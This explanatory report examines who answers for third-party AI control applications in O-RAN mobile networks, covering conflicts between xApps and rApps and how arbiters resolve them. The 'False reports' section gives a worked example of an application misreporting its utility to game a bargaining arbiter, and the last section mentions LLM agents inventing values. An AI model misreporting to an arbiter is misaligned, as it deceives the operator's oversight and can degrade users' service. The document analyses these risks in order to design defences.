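# Who answers for third-party AI controllers in shared mobile networks

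## Who runs the AI applications in an open mobile network?

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network, mainly base stations, that connects phones by radio. An operator, the company that runs the network and sells service to users, traditionally bought each base station as a sealed unit from one of a few manufacturers, with the software that tuned the radio included. In Open RAN, the operator instead combines parts from several vendors through open interfaces. O-RAN is the version specified by the O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry body founded in 2018. In an O-RAN network, the operator can also install control software from outside companies, much of it based on machine learning, which changes radio settings while people are on the phone. A bad change can cut off a neighbourhood or make an emergency call fail. Several companies usually have some part in such a change, so working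 out who answers for it starts with identifying what each company controls.

### Base stations and their controllers

O-RAN splits a base station into three units (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, *Understanding O-RAN*, 2022). The radio unit sits close to the antennas and handles the simplest steps of signal processing. The distributed unit, often an ordinary server near the cell site, does the rest of the signal processing and allots airtime to phones. The central unit manages each phone's connection from start to finish, along with encryption and service quality. Each unit can come from a different manufacturer.

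Two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs), software platforms that host control applications, sit above these units. In each control loop, an application receives measurements, including key performance indicators (KPIs) such as the share of dropped calls, computes a new value for a control parameter such as transmit power, and sends it back. The near-real-time RIC runs loops of between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, and its applications are called xApps. The non-real-time RIC runs loops longer than 1 second, and its applications are called rApps. rApp loops usually take minutes to hours, according to Sbeglia Nin in *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform*.

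Four interfaces matter for the applications:

- E2 links the near-real-time RIC to the central and distributed units. Measurements come up through it and xApps' commands go down.
- A1 links the two RICs. It carries policies, guidance and machine-learning models from the slower controller to the faster one.
- O1 links the management system to the other parts of the RAN, for configuration changes and for reports on faults and performance.
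- R1 links an rApp to the platform that hosts it. An rApp has no line of its own to a base station and reaches the A1 and O1 services through R1.

The non-real-time RIC belongs to a larger management system, Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), and vendors often sell the two as one product.

Neither controller can act in less than 10 milliseconds. To fill that gap, *dApp Architecture and Interfaces* (Polese, D'Oro and colleagues, 2026) proposes dApps, small applications that run on the same hardware as the distributed or central unit and talk to it through a new interface, E3. The prototype completed a control loop in under 450 microseconds. A dApp can also read raw radio samples and users' data packets, which stay inside the base station because of privacy rules or their volume. The proposal comes from researchers at Northeastern University, SoftBank and NVIDIA and does not represent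 the O-RAN ALLIANCE's position.

### One rApp and one xApp at work

Rakuten Symphony, the network-software company of Japan's Rakuten group, took part in a demonstration that used both kinds of application to save electricity. The partners trained a machine-learning model to interpret traffic patterns and work out energy-saving policies. An rApp passed the policies to an xApp, which adjusted the antennas. This cut power use by almost 25 percent under optimal conditions.

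Suppose an rApp and an xApp work together in a business district. The rApp forecasts that traffic will fall after eight in the evening and sends the xApp a policy to save energy in these cells as long as connection speeds stay above a set minimum. The xApp reads the load in each cell and switches off some antenna elements, one cell at a time. When load returns, it switches them on again. The rApp never controls an antenna directly, and the xApp can apply the policy without receiving the reason for it. If a phone at the edge of a cell loses its signal that evening, the forecast, the policy, the xApp's choice of cell and the minimum speed that someone at the operator chose have all contributed.

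The operator's staff may not have chosen the applications themselves. Polese and colleagues describe a function of the non-real-time RIC that lets the operator state a goal in a high-level language, after which the platform selects the rApps and xApps to deploy. Staff may also supervise the software only lightly while it runs. In *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026), an engineering lead at a large North American operator says that when a site goes down, the system tilts neighbouring cells to cover the gap and "we just let it run".

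### What operators had deployed by late 2026

Nearly all of the commercial activity involves rApps. The market study *RAN Automation, SON, RIC, rApps, xApps & dApps in the AI-RAN Era* (SNS Telecom & IT, 2026) reports that rApps have become the preferred way to automate multi-vendor networks, while reluctance among the makers of distributed and central units has held back xApps and the near-real-time RIC. That reluctance is understandable because an xApp needs a fast control channel into another company's base-station software, whereas an rApp works through the management layer, where operators have used automation tools since the early 2010s.

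In the best-known milestone, AT&T (2025) announced in July 2025 that it was the first operator in the world to use a third-party rApp to optimise its live production network. Ericsson's *AT&T deploys first third-party rApp on live production network* (2025) makes the same claim in the same words, as the release was joint, and Sbeglia Nin reported it as a claim. It covers only one rApp, which optimised the live network through Ericsson's platform and the R1 interface after extensive testing. Neither company said how many cells were involved or named the rApp's vendor, so an outsider could not have told which company was responsible for the software.

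In May 2025 Rakuten Symphony (2025) announced "one of the world's first" nationwide RIC deployments in a commercial Open RAN network, with rApps that Rakuten Mobile, the group's operator, had written. That came before AT&T's announcement but involved no outside vendor, so the two do not conflict. In February 2026 Rakuten Symphony (2026) claimed the first nationwide deployment of third-party RIC applications aligned with O-RAN standards, and named AirHop Communications and Future Connections as partners. But in the body of the announcement, it describes the companies as still "integrating" third-party and in-house rApps, and it does not say how many of the outside applications run across the whole country.

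Catalogues have grown faster than confirmed deployments. Ericsson's directory of rApps held just over 20 at its public launch in October 2024, when Mobile Europe counted 28 member companies. By July 2025 Ericsson put the figure at more than 60. TechAfrica News' *Ericsson Showcases AI-Powered Autonomous Networks at MWC 2026 with EIAP and rApps* (2026), which reproduces Ericsson's own text, gives 88 rApps and 89 members, including 68 software vendors and 20 operators. A listing means only that an rApp is on offer. AT&T is the only operator named in that text as having run rApps on a live network through Ericsson's platform, and validation at Swisscom is described as "near completion".

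Operators expect much more than this. Van der Lande and colleagues surveyed 50 large operators in January 2026, and respondents expected the volume of automation that rApps deliver to more than triple within two years. Ericsson commissioned the survey, and planning is easier than deploying, so the figure is better evidence of operators' optimism than of what their networks do. SNS Telecom & IT reports that adoption of the slower controller is picking up at AT&T, Verizon, Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom, Telstra and others. In RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum* (2026), it projects that spending on these platforms and their applications will grow by 40 percent a year through 2030.

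This is happening while enthusiasm for Open RAN itself cools. The consultancy Analysys Mason (2026) found that Open RAN had lost momentum and that operators had made minimal progress towards openness in the RAN over the past year. Both trends can continue because rApps do not need a fully open network. Ericsson advertises that its platform can also manage conventional, purpose-built base stations, both its own and other manufacturers'. Outside software can therefore change the settings of networks that are not open. In April 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *AI-driven network intelligence is moving from experimentation to industrial-scale deployments* (2026) listed inconsistent data models, trust and slow standardisation of O1 among the problems still to be solved.

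Evidence on xApps still comes mostly from laboratories and trials. *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats deploying AI inside an xApp as a research problem. Applications may even bypass xApps and go straight to dApps. SNS Telecom & IT reports that Nokia, NVIDIA and others have committed to support E3, the interface for dApps.

### The parties and what each controls

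At least ten parties have some hold on what an application does to a network, or on what happens after it does harm.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Operator | Which applications run, on which cells and towards which goals; whether to switch one off |
| Platform vendor | The RIC, the data and settings it opens to each application, and usually the arbiter, the component that accepts, changes or rejects conflicting requests |
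| Application vendor | The application's code, its trained model and its updates |
| Base-station vendor | The units that carry out the commands, and how far they open to outside software |
| Cloud host | The servers on which the platform or the applications run |
| Integrator | How the parts fit together and how they are set up at installation |
| Operators sharing the network | Service to their own customers; their say over common settings depends on the sharing agreement |
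| Test laboratory | The tests it runs and the certificates it issues |
| Regulator | Licence conditions, service duties and penalties |
| User | The phone and the choice of operator |

One company can fill several of these roles. Ericsson supplies the platform, sells its own rApps on it and makes base stations. Rakuten Mobile was both operator and application vendor in its 2025 deployment. It wrote the rApps itself and runs them on a sister company's platform. An operator in that position has few outside companies to blame if something goes wrong.

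More than one company can also fill a single role. *From rApps to autonomous networks* (Pearce, 2026) introduces an rApp that Forsk and Rimedo Labs built jointly for Ericsson's platform. One change of setting would thus involve three suppliers, not counting the base-station vendor or the cloud host. There may also be several base-station vendors. According to SNS Telecom & IT, Rakuten's network has 350,000 cells with equipment from ten manufacturers.

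Control also depends on how vendors sell their software. TechAfrica News (2026) reported that Ericsson now offers rApps as a service on Amazon's cloud, and 72 percent of the operators surveyed by van der Lande and colleagues expect such subscriptions to become the main licensing model. A vendor that sells a service keeps updating the code and retraining the model, so it retains some control over the network for as long as the contract lasts, whereas a vendor that sells a copy of its software loses much of its control over that copy at delivery. In the same survey, 94 percent of operators said they plan to use AI agents to coordinate several rApps within two years. If an outside company supplies the agent, the table needs a row for that company.

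Companies also leave this market. SNS Telecom & IT notes that VMware has quit it altogether and that Nokia has bought Juniper Networks' former RIC and SMO business. An operator that wants to know why a discontinued platform let a command through may find that nobody is still responsible for explaining it.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these words interchangeably after an outage, but they mean different things. A company is responsible for a setting if choosing it was the company's job, or if something the company did helped bring it about.

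Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a vendor that publishes an account of an outage on its website has not yet been held to account, because it has not explained itself to anyone who can question it further or penalise it.

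Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. A party can have this duty without having done anything wrong, and wrongdoing does not always create it.

If the energy-saving pair leaves a street without coverage just as somebody dials an emergency number, the rApp's vendor may be responsible, because its model misjudged the evening's traffic. The operator may have to account for the failure to a telecoms regulator, before which the vendor may never appear. Whether either owes the caller money depends on contracts and the country's law, and it is possible that neither does.

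In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability for software: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, owning software while disclaiming liability for it, and the problem of many hands. The last arises when so many people contribute to a product that no one person seems responsible for the harm. The person closest to the accident often did not make the decisions that led to it. One of her main cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failings in its software, its design and its maker's response to early reports.

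Nissenbaum thought people could still be to blame for a harm that many had contributed to, and she argued for keeping accountability distinct from liability to compensate. Compensation can be divided, and once one company has paid the victim in full, the others owe the victim nothing more. But one company's explanation does not excuse the others from giving theirs. Even if the operator fully explains why it installed an application, the application's vendor still has to explain why the model misjudged the traffic.

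In the Therac-25 case, most of the people involved worked for one manufacturer. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), studied systems that separate companies produce together, with data flowing between them. They describe an "accountability horizon" beyond which a company cannot tell who does what. A company can see its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps a step further. An operator therefore knows whose rApp it installed, but may not know who trained the model inside it or on whose data.

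A mobile network involves more than a chain, because applications from different vendors also run side by side on one platform and act on the same cells. These vendors may have no contract with one another and may not know that the others' products are there.

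## How do sound applications cause harm together?

Two applications from different vendors can each work as advertised but together cause dropped calls when they run on the same cells. The example below, including its numbers, is invented, but it follows a pattern that Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) describe in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*.

### The energy saver and the load balancer

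An operator runs two xApps on one near-real-time RIC. Vendor A's energy saver lowers transmit power in quiet cells. Vendor B's load balancer moves phones out of crowded ones.

One evening a cell fills up, and the load balancer moves 40 users to the neighbouring cell. It does this by changing the cell individual offset, a bonus added to one cell's signal when the network selects which cell serves a phone. With a large enough bonus, the neighbour takes over phones that still receive the crowded cell more strongly. A few seconds later the energy saver, using measurements taken before the 40 users arrived, classifies the neighbour as nearly idle and halves its power. This cuts the neighbour's signal at each phone by about 3 decibels (dB), since 10 log₁₀(½) ≈ −3.

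For example, a phone near the edge of both cells might receive the crowded cell at −105 dBm and the neighbour at −108 dBm (numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal). It needs at least −110 dBm to hold a call. The load balancer gives the neighbour a bonus of 8 dB.

| Which application acts | Cell that serves the phone | Signal | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Crowded cell | −105 dBm | Holds |
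| Load balancer only | Neighbour | −108 dBm | Holds |
| Energy saver only | Crowded cell | −105 dBm | Holds |
| Both | Neighbour | −111 dBm | Drops |

The network does not hand the phone back, because with the bonus the neighbouring cell still counts as −103 dBm and ranks ahead of the crowded cell. Several of the 40 users lose their calls this way, including one who is talking to the emergency services. Yet both vendors have delivered what they sold, because the crowded cell is less crowded and the neighbouring cell uses less electricity.

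### Why neither vendor could see it coming

Wadud and colleagues describe the network with one equation:

k(t+1) = f(p(t), w(t))

Here p(t) lists all control parameters at time t, whichever application set them, and w(t) lists outside conditions, such as traffic and the state of the radio channel. The function f represents how the network turns these settings and conditions into k(t+1), the KPIs one step later. In the example, the neighbour's power and the offset are two entries in p, the evening crowd is part of w, and the number of dropped calls is an entry in k.

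Each application sets a few entries of p and receives a few entries of k. When vendor A tested its energy saver alone, the offset stayed at one value, so vendor A learned only how dropped calls respond to power at that offset, which is a small part of f. More tests at that offset would not have helped. The harm from the combination is the result with both changes, minus the result with each change alone, plus the result with neither. For the phone in the table, that is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 dropped call, so the whole loss comes from the combination and doesn't show up in either vendor's own tests.

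Outside conditions make it hard for Vendor A to learn the rest of f from live data. Djidjev and Kaminski (2026), of Idaho National Laboratory, point out in *Detecting Control and Response Events for AI-Enabled Radio Access Networks* that a KPI can change a lot when no application has acted, and that background variation can hide a response that an application did cause. They found no public dataset in which the true links between parameters and KPIs are known, so they had to generate artificial data with links they chose themselves.

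The platform is better placed than either vendor because it can log the requests of every application it hosts. But it still has to estimate f, which is large. Wadud and colleagues report more than 2,000 adjustable parameters per cell. By their count, 20 applications sharing just five parameters produce about 10,000 combinations to check in every control interval.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

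The O-RAN ALLIANCE's specifications divide conflicts between xApps into three types, and researchers apply the same types to rApps.

In a direct conflict, two applications set the same control parameter to incompatible values. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) gives the example of a coverage application that asks for 1 dB more transmit power in a cell while an energy saver asks for 1 dB less in the same half second. If the platform passes both commands on, the later one overwrites the earlier, and the application that sent the earlier one is not notified. The intended improvement does not happen, so that application sends its command again in the next cycle. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) adds that the application may also draw the wrong conclusion about what its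 command did. An application that learns from experience could then get worse at its job.

Applications that control the same parameter do not always conflict. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, a survey by Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), describes simulations in which two applications share a parameter without trouble because some results are acceptable to both.

In an indirect conflict, the applications change different parameters that are known to affect the same KPI. Adamczyk and Kliks give the example of one xApp that tilts an antenna and another that changes the cell individual offset. Both changes move the boundary at which phones switch cells. If each xApp keeps reacting to the other's last change, the boundary moves back and forth, and phones near it switch repeatedly between cells.

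An implicit conflict arises from a dependency that nobody had recorded. In the survey's example, an energy-saving application switches off one of a cell's carriers, the blocks of spectrum on which it transmits. With less capacity, the cell becomes congested and connection speeds fall. A second application is supposed to keep those speeds up, but it has no data that would explain the fall. The platform can detect such a conflict only after a KPI has worsened.

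Specialists have also had trouble telling indirect conflicts from implicit ones. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, say that the ALLIANCE's definitions are incomplete and that other researchers have labelled indirect conflicts as implicit. Under their definition, an implicit conflict becomes indirect as soon as somebody adds the missing dependency to the records, even though the radio physics hasn't changed.

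The clash between the energy saver and the load balancer is therefore indirect if the operator's records link the neighbour's power to dropped calls among the users moved there, and implicit if they do not. In the system Wadud and colleagues propose, the operator lists each application's parameters and KPIs when deploying it. This has some bearing on who answers for the emergency call, because an operator will struggle to call a failure unforeseeable if the dependency was in its own database, and one that kept poor records may have to explain why.

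### Conflicts between controllers

Most research deals with applications on a single RIC, where one platform receives all the requests. Applications on different RICs can also conflict if their cells are close together. Adamczyk and Kliks describe two near-real-time RICs that keep handing the same phone back and forth across the border between their areas. According to Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, such conflicts often arise where operators share spectrum or use a neutral host (a company that runs radio equipment for several operators). They found no O-RAN specification for resolving conflicts between RICs, so operators have to rely on general management interfaces and agreements with each other.

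Conflicts also occur between the slow and fast layers, where an xApp may act against a policy that an rApp has set. If the xApp makes a decision every half second and the rApp reviews its policy once an hour, the xApp makes 7,200 decisions between reviews. Adding dApps would create another layer, in which an xApp's command can conflict with a scheduling decision that a dApp makes inside the base station.

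Timing can cause trouble even between two rApps. If one acts before the network has settled after the other's change, it bases its decision on measurements of a network that is still adjusting.

### The same conflicts in 4G

Engineers used to retune base stations by hand from time to time. With 4G, the standards body 3GPP introduced self-organising networks, in which separate software functions balanced load, adjusted handovers and detected failed cells.

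These functions soon interfered with each other. The survey describes a load-balancing function that lowered a cell's offset to move users out, while a handover function raised the same offset to stop phones switching too early, so neither could reach a stable setting. The two functions also conflicted when they changed different settings. Quicker handovers relieved a crowded cell but caused more lost connections. The handover function then tightened its thresholds, and the load balancer could no longer move users out of the cell.

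One vendor usually built all of these functions and could coordinate them. Its engineers could list the interactions, limit how far the load balancer moved the offset, or add a coordinator above both functions. An operator whose calls dropped could ask the same supplier about either function. This account is slightly simplified, however. The survey calls the 4G arrangement single-vendor in one place and "mostly integrated" in another, and Adamczyk and Kliks note that self-organising networks were meant to cut the cost of running equipment from several vendors.

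Machine learning made coordination harder even with a single vendor. When functions learn their own policies, engineers cannot list all the interactions during design, and two functions trained separately may each behave sensibly but perform badly together.

O-RAN then divided the functions among independent owners. Operators generally can't see an application's code or internal model, and competing vendors have little reason to show theirs to one another. Researchers have trained pairs of applications together so that they learn to cooperate, but vendors A and B would have to agree to joint training, and the approach scales badly to more applications.

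O-RAN improves on 4G by putting the data needed to spot a clash between applications in one place. Adamczyk and Kliks explain that a self-organising function in 4G acted on data from its own base station, whereas a RIC can collect data from every cell it manages. However, the knowledge of how the applications work is scattered.

### How much harm researchers have measured

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, by Wadud and colleagues, simulates a direct conflict over transmit power between an energy-saving application and one that tunes handovers. The simulation ran for 540 seconds in ns3-oran, software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It included 117 simulated phones and 13 Vodafone cells, whose positions in a 400 by 500 metre area of central Dublin came from an open database.

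In the episode they plot, the energy saver cuts power, and throughput (the rate at which data reach the phones) drops below its target for ten seconds, until conflict-handling software raises the power again. The researchers had set ten seconds as the trigger time for detection, so the figure doesn't show how long such a fault would last if left alone. They were mainly interested in how fast software can classify a conflict. The episode is good evidence that a clash can break a service target, but it is poor evidence of how often that would happen or how bad it would be.

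The same researchers' triage study shows the size of the harm more clearly. It again simulated 13 base stations and 117 phones, this time with an energy-saving application in conflict with a coverage application, and repeated the test under 20 sets of random conditions. When the platform let every command through, throughput averaged 68.4 megabits per second and the signal was below the required minimum in 92.8 percent of checks. When the coverage application always won, throughput rose to 76.8 megabits per second and the share of failed checks fell to 78.5 percent. Letting every command through therefore gave about 11 percent less throughput than this very crude rule. It also used 2 percent more energy, even though the rule overruled the energy saver every time.

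These figures do not isolate the harm from the conflict, because the researchers did not report a run with only one of the applications. Even their best method left the signal too weak in 58.2 percent of checks, and much of the weakness may have come from the simulated streets.

An older simulation found much smaller effects. In *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps*, Adamczyk and Kliks (2023) ran a load balancer and a handover application together for 200 seconds, with eight base stations and 310 users. They first let the applications compete freely, then compared the results with two rules that each gave one application priority and blocked the other for a while after a conflict.

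| Result | No intervention | Handover application has priority | Load balancer has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 63.27% | 65.50% | 63.02% |
| Blocked calls | 547 | 542 | 508 |
| Lost radio connections | 204 | 204 | 217 |
| Back-and-forth handovers | 3,371 | 3,273 | 3,476 |

The abstract reports a significant reduction in lost connections, but in the table the number stays the same or rises, depending on which application gets priority. If the conflict did serious damage in this set-up, neither priority rule repaired it.

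A strong conflict over settings can also have only a mild effect on service. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, a 2026 study, examined an energy saver and an application that maximises throughput, both controlling the same radio capacity. The two applications' settings differed sharply, but throughput and the amount of data waiting to be sent differed much less, so counting conflicts is a poor way to estimate harm.

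Most of this evidence comes from simulations. Of the 71 O-RAN papers in the survey by Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 41 rely on simulation and 19 on test controllers or laboratory testbeds. One of the testbed studies introduced PACIFISTA, a framework for measuring conflicts before deployment. Tests with real radios tend to involve very few phones. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) lists one test with a single phone and another with three, and the survey mentions one with five. Researchers have also used past data from about 800 cells of a real 4G network, but only to predict the effects of changing settings.

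The survey describes no case in which clashing applications harmed users of a live network, and no such incident appears to be publicly documented. This is weak evidence that the applications are safe to run together, because the survey covers research papers, not operators' fault logs, and few operators yet run xApps from outside vendors, so such conflicts have had little chance to occur. An operator that did have one might also have blamed the dropped calls on heavy traffic or bad radio conditions.

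## Who decides when two applications disagree?

When the energy saver and the load balancer send incompatible commands, the O-RAN design leaves the decision to the platform that hosts them, the near-real-time RIC. Its conflict mitigation function is meant to detect and resolve clashes between xApps, and the arbiter is the part of that function that decides. Any decision leaves one side worse off. If the arbiter stops the energy saver from halving the neighbouring cell's power, the 40 users keep their calls and the operator pays for more electricity. The company that wrote the arbiter and the people who set its priorities therefore contribute to the outcome, along with the two application vendors.

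### Intercepting and blocking commands

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2022 architecture specification named this function but left its methods for later study. In 2023 Adamczyk and Kliks proposed a framework to fill the gap, and several later designs build on it. It has four steps:

1. The platform sends every xApp command to the conflict mitigation function before any base station receives it. The function records the time, the sender, the cell or user concerned, the parameters and the intended duration of the change.
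2. A detection agent compares the command with earlier commands that are still in force.
3. If it finds a conflict, a resolution agent applies a rule, such as a fixed priority for one of the xApps.
4. The resolution agent passes the command on, changes it or blocks it.

Detection depends on the type of conflict. For a direct conflict, the agent looks for an earlier command that changes the same parameter for the same cell or user. For an indirect conflict, it checks a list of parameter groups. Antenna tilt and the cell individual offset would share a group, for example. The operator can enter these groups by hand, a standard can define them, or the platform can learn them. Implicit conflicts have no such list, so the agent waits until a KPI gets worse, looks for commands that came shortly before, and adds one to a counter for each. It reports a conflict only when a counter passes a threshold,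 and by then the commands have already taken effect.

In the evening example, the framework would catch the power cut in time only if the neighbour's power and the offset were in the same group. Otherwise it would react only after calls had dropped repeatedly.

Adamczyk and Kliks tested the framework on a simulated city network with 19 base stations, 380 users and two xApps, one that tuned handovers and one that balanced load. When the handover xApp had priority, handovers fell by more than 7 percent, but the network blocked more calls because the load balancer could no longer relieve full cells. When the load balancer had priority, blocked calls fell by more than 7 percent, but lost connections and handovers increased. The researchers preferred to give the handover xApp priority. An operator most worried about callers who cannot get through might favor the load balancer and accept more dropped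 calls.

*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with real radio signals at a Virginia Tech laboratory that the O-RAN ALLIANCE has approved for testing. One base station served three phones and divided its capacity between two slices, virtual networks that share the same equipment. One xApp gave slice A, which carried priority traffic, a share that grew with its number of phones, and the other always split the capacity evenly. With one phone on each slice, both formulas gave slice A 50 percent. When a second phone joined slice A, the first formula gave it 58 percent and the second still gave it 50. Both xApps sent their values every ten seconds, so the allocation kept changing.

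The researchers then set the arbiter to reject the second xApp's command whenever the two clashed. They made ten runs with the arbiter and ten without. The standard deviation of download speed fell by 78 percent, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. Average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but runs within each group varied by much more than that, so the evidence of a gain in speed is weak. The gain in stability is convincing for a simple direct conflict. It would probably have been just as large if the arbiter had always favoured the even split, since either rule stops the switching. The test supports having a fixed winner but doesn't show which application should win.

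### Bargaining over a setting

A priority rule gives one application its full request and the other nothing, while bargaining methods look for a value in between. *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN* (2023) applied two such methods to xApps. In the simpler one, each application has a utility function that scores every possible value of the disputed parameter. The arbiter chooses the value that gives the highest product of the utilities, called the Nash social welfare.

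Suppose, using invented numbers, that an energy saver and a coverage application disagree about a cell's transmit power p, which can lie between 40 and 46 dBm (10 to 40 watts). The energy saver's utility is (46 − p)/6 and the coverage application's is (p − 40)/6, so each runs from 0 to 1. Maximizing the sum of the utilities doesn't settle the disagreement, because the sum is 1 at every power level. Maximizing their product, (46 − p)(p − 40)/36, gives 43 dBm, where each application has a utility of one half. The product is zero if either utility is zero, so this method never leaves one application with zero utility when some setting gives both more than zero.

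The second method, named after the economists Eisenberg and Gale, lets the operator give applications different weights. Doubling the coverage application's weight squares its utility, so the arbiter maximises (46 − p)(p − 40)². This product peaks at 44 dBm, where p − 40 is twice 46 − p.

The coverage vendor can also raise the power without the operator's help. Suppose its application falsely reports that no value below 43 dBm is useful, and gives its utility as (p − 43)/3. With equal weights, the product now peaks at 44.5 dBm, halfway between 43 and 46.

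| What the arbiter receives | Power chosen | Energy saver's true utility | Coverage application's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports, equal weights | 43 dBm (20 W) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True reports, double weight for coverage | 44 dBm (25 W) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| False report from coverage, equal weights | 44.5 dBm (28 W) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In this case, the vendor gains more from the false report than it would have from a doubled weight, and the operator's settings still show equal weights for both applications.

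Even with honest reports, a compromise can leave both applications short of what they need. *QACM* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) therefore adds quality requirements and looks for the value at which as many xApps as possible meet theirs. If the coverage application needs a utility of at least 0.6 and the energy saver at least 0.3, the Nash solution of 43 dBm does not meet the coverage application's requirement, but any value from 43.6 to 44.2 dBm satisfies both. In tests on a model with five artificial xApps and on a simulated direct conflict, QACM kept to the requirements better than either older method.

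QACM needs a way to predict how each xApp's KPIs respond to the disputed setting, and it acts only after another component has detected the conflict. Adamczyk and Kliks later objected that it is impractical when the xApps come from several vendors, because it requires inputs that xApps do not normally provide.

### False reports

The problem of false reports predates O-RAN. In cognitive autonomous networks, a learning-based successor to the self-organising networks of 4G, each function reports its preferred settings to a controller, along with how useful they are to it. Wadud and colleagues note in their survey that a function can gain by reporting falsely, yet much of the work on bargaining, including in O-RAN, assumes truthful reports.

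Economists' standard remedy for exaggerated reports is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported utility and charges each participant for the loss that its presence causes the others. Exaggerating then raises a participant's own charge, and under the usual assumptions truthful reporting is the best strategy. None of the network studies in the survey uses this mechanism or any other that makes truthful reporting the best strategy. Applying it would be hard because applications' actions affect each other, their utilities depend on uncertain KPIs, and they generally can't pay one another. Wadud and colleagues suggest other protections, such as audit scores and non-monetary penalties.

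It may also be hard to prove that a report was false. The coverage vendor could defend its 43 dBm minimum as a safety margin. To refute that, the operator would have to run the application at 42 dBm and measure coverage, possibly with real customers on the network. A contract that forbids false reports would help only if it also gave the operator a way to test them.

### Arbiters that learn or vote

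In *ACCoRD*, Adamczyk and Kliks (2026) replaced their fixed priority rule with a neural network. It receives the conflicting commands and the state of the cell and its users. For each command, it either lets the command through, raises the value by one step, lowers it by one step, or rejects the command and blocks the xApp for ten seconds. After each decision, the arbiter measures the change in lost connections, blocked calls and back-and-forth handovers, and it learns to keep all three low. Operators can weight the three differently, but in the study they had equal weight.

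The researchers trained the network for 10,000 simulated seconds and compared it with fixed rules across 36 arrangements of users. Their score, where lower is better, weighted a lost connection or a blocked call eight times as heavily as a back-and-forth handover.

| Users | No arbiter | Handover application has priority | Load balancer has priority | ACCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 303 | 292 | 330 | 298 |
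| 76 | 424 | 413 | 449 | 403 |
| 100 | 583 | 569 | 603 | 550 |

In the busiest network, ACCoRD scored about 6 percent better than no arbiter and 3 percent better than the best fixed rule. In the quietest network, the fixed rule scored better than ACCoRD. At every load, giving the load balancer priority was worse than having no arbiter, so a badly chosen priority can do more harm than leaving the conflict unresolved.

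In one run the researchers examined closely, ACCoRD had learned to reject every conflicting change to the cell individual offset, the only parameter that the load balancer controls. In nearly 64 percent of conflicts, it rejected all the commands involved. The researchers describe this as a filter that puts stability first. The load balancer's vendor might reasonably object that the arbiter had disabled its product in every conflict, under a policy that nobody wrote down or approved. ACCoRD has no formal guarantee, and its evaluation covers only indirect conflicts between two xApps in simulation.

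In a design called TACIT, when one rApp proposes a change, the others predict its effect on their own KPIs and vote on it. The system combines the votes through Nash social welfare, giving more weight to rApps with a good reputation, and then adjusts reputations based on the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues tested TACIT with seven rApps in a simulated network of 19 cells, where it reduced the influence of a failing rApp, according to Wadud and colleagues. An rApp that overstates the harm to its own KPIs may lose reputation over time, but the survey's finding about honesty also applies here. The reputations are also only as reliable as the method that links each outcome to a particular change. Because TACIT has no central arbiter, after a bad decision the operator would have to ask several vendors why their applications voted for it.

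An arbiter can also leave a conflict alone. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a system that weighs the cost of each intervention against its expected benefit. In 30 simulated runs with four xApps, the system intervened in 19.8 percent of conflict episodes, put off a decision in 66.8 percent and tolerated the remaining 13.4 percent. Its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of a system that always intervened, though this measure favors selective systems because it averages only over the interventions made. If a call drops during a tolerated conflict, the operator will have to explain why its platform detected the problem and did nothing.

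### Arbiters for autonomous agents

Some researchers expect AI agents, including those built on large language models, to take over the work of xApps and rApps. Such an agent may request something impossible or make up a value, so two designs from 2026 accept agents' proposals only as untrusted input.

*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts all requirements into three layers. Physical limits, such as a cell's maximum power, are at the top. The operator's rules come next, such as a minimum connection speed for a list of protected users. The xApps' own targets are at the bottom, and only these can go unmet. The xApps do not control the network directly. They submit their targets to an arbiter, which computes an action that respects the upper two layers. If the arbiter cannot meet all the targets that the xApps have marked as essential, it first minimizes the shortfall in the operator's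 highest priority class. It then holds that result fixed while it minimizes the shortfall in the next class, so it will not add even a small shortfall in a higher class to avoid a large one in a lower class.

The arbiter also returns a "conflict certificate" that lists which targets it relaxed, by how much, and which limits prevented it from meeting them. In tests with ChatGPT and Claude models acting as xApps, the certificates helped the models revise impossible requests. With them, targets went unmet in 24 to 29 percent of rounds, compared with 79 to 99 percent when the models received little or no feedback.

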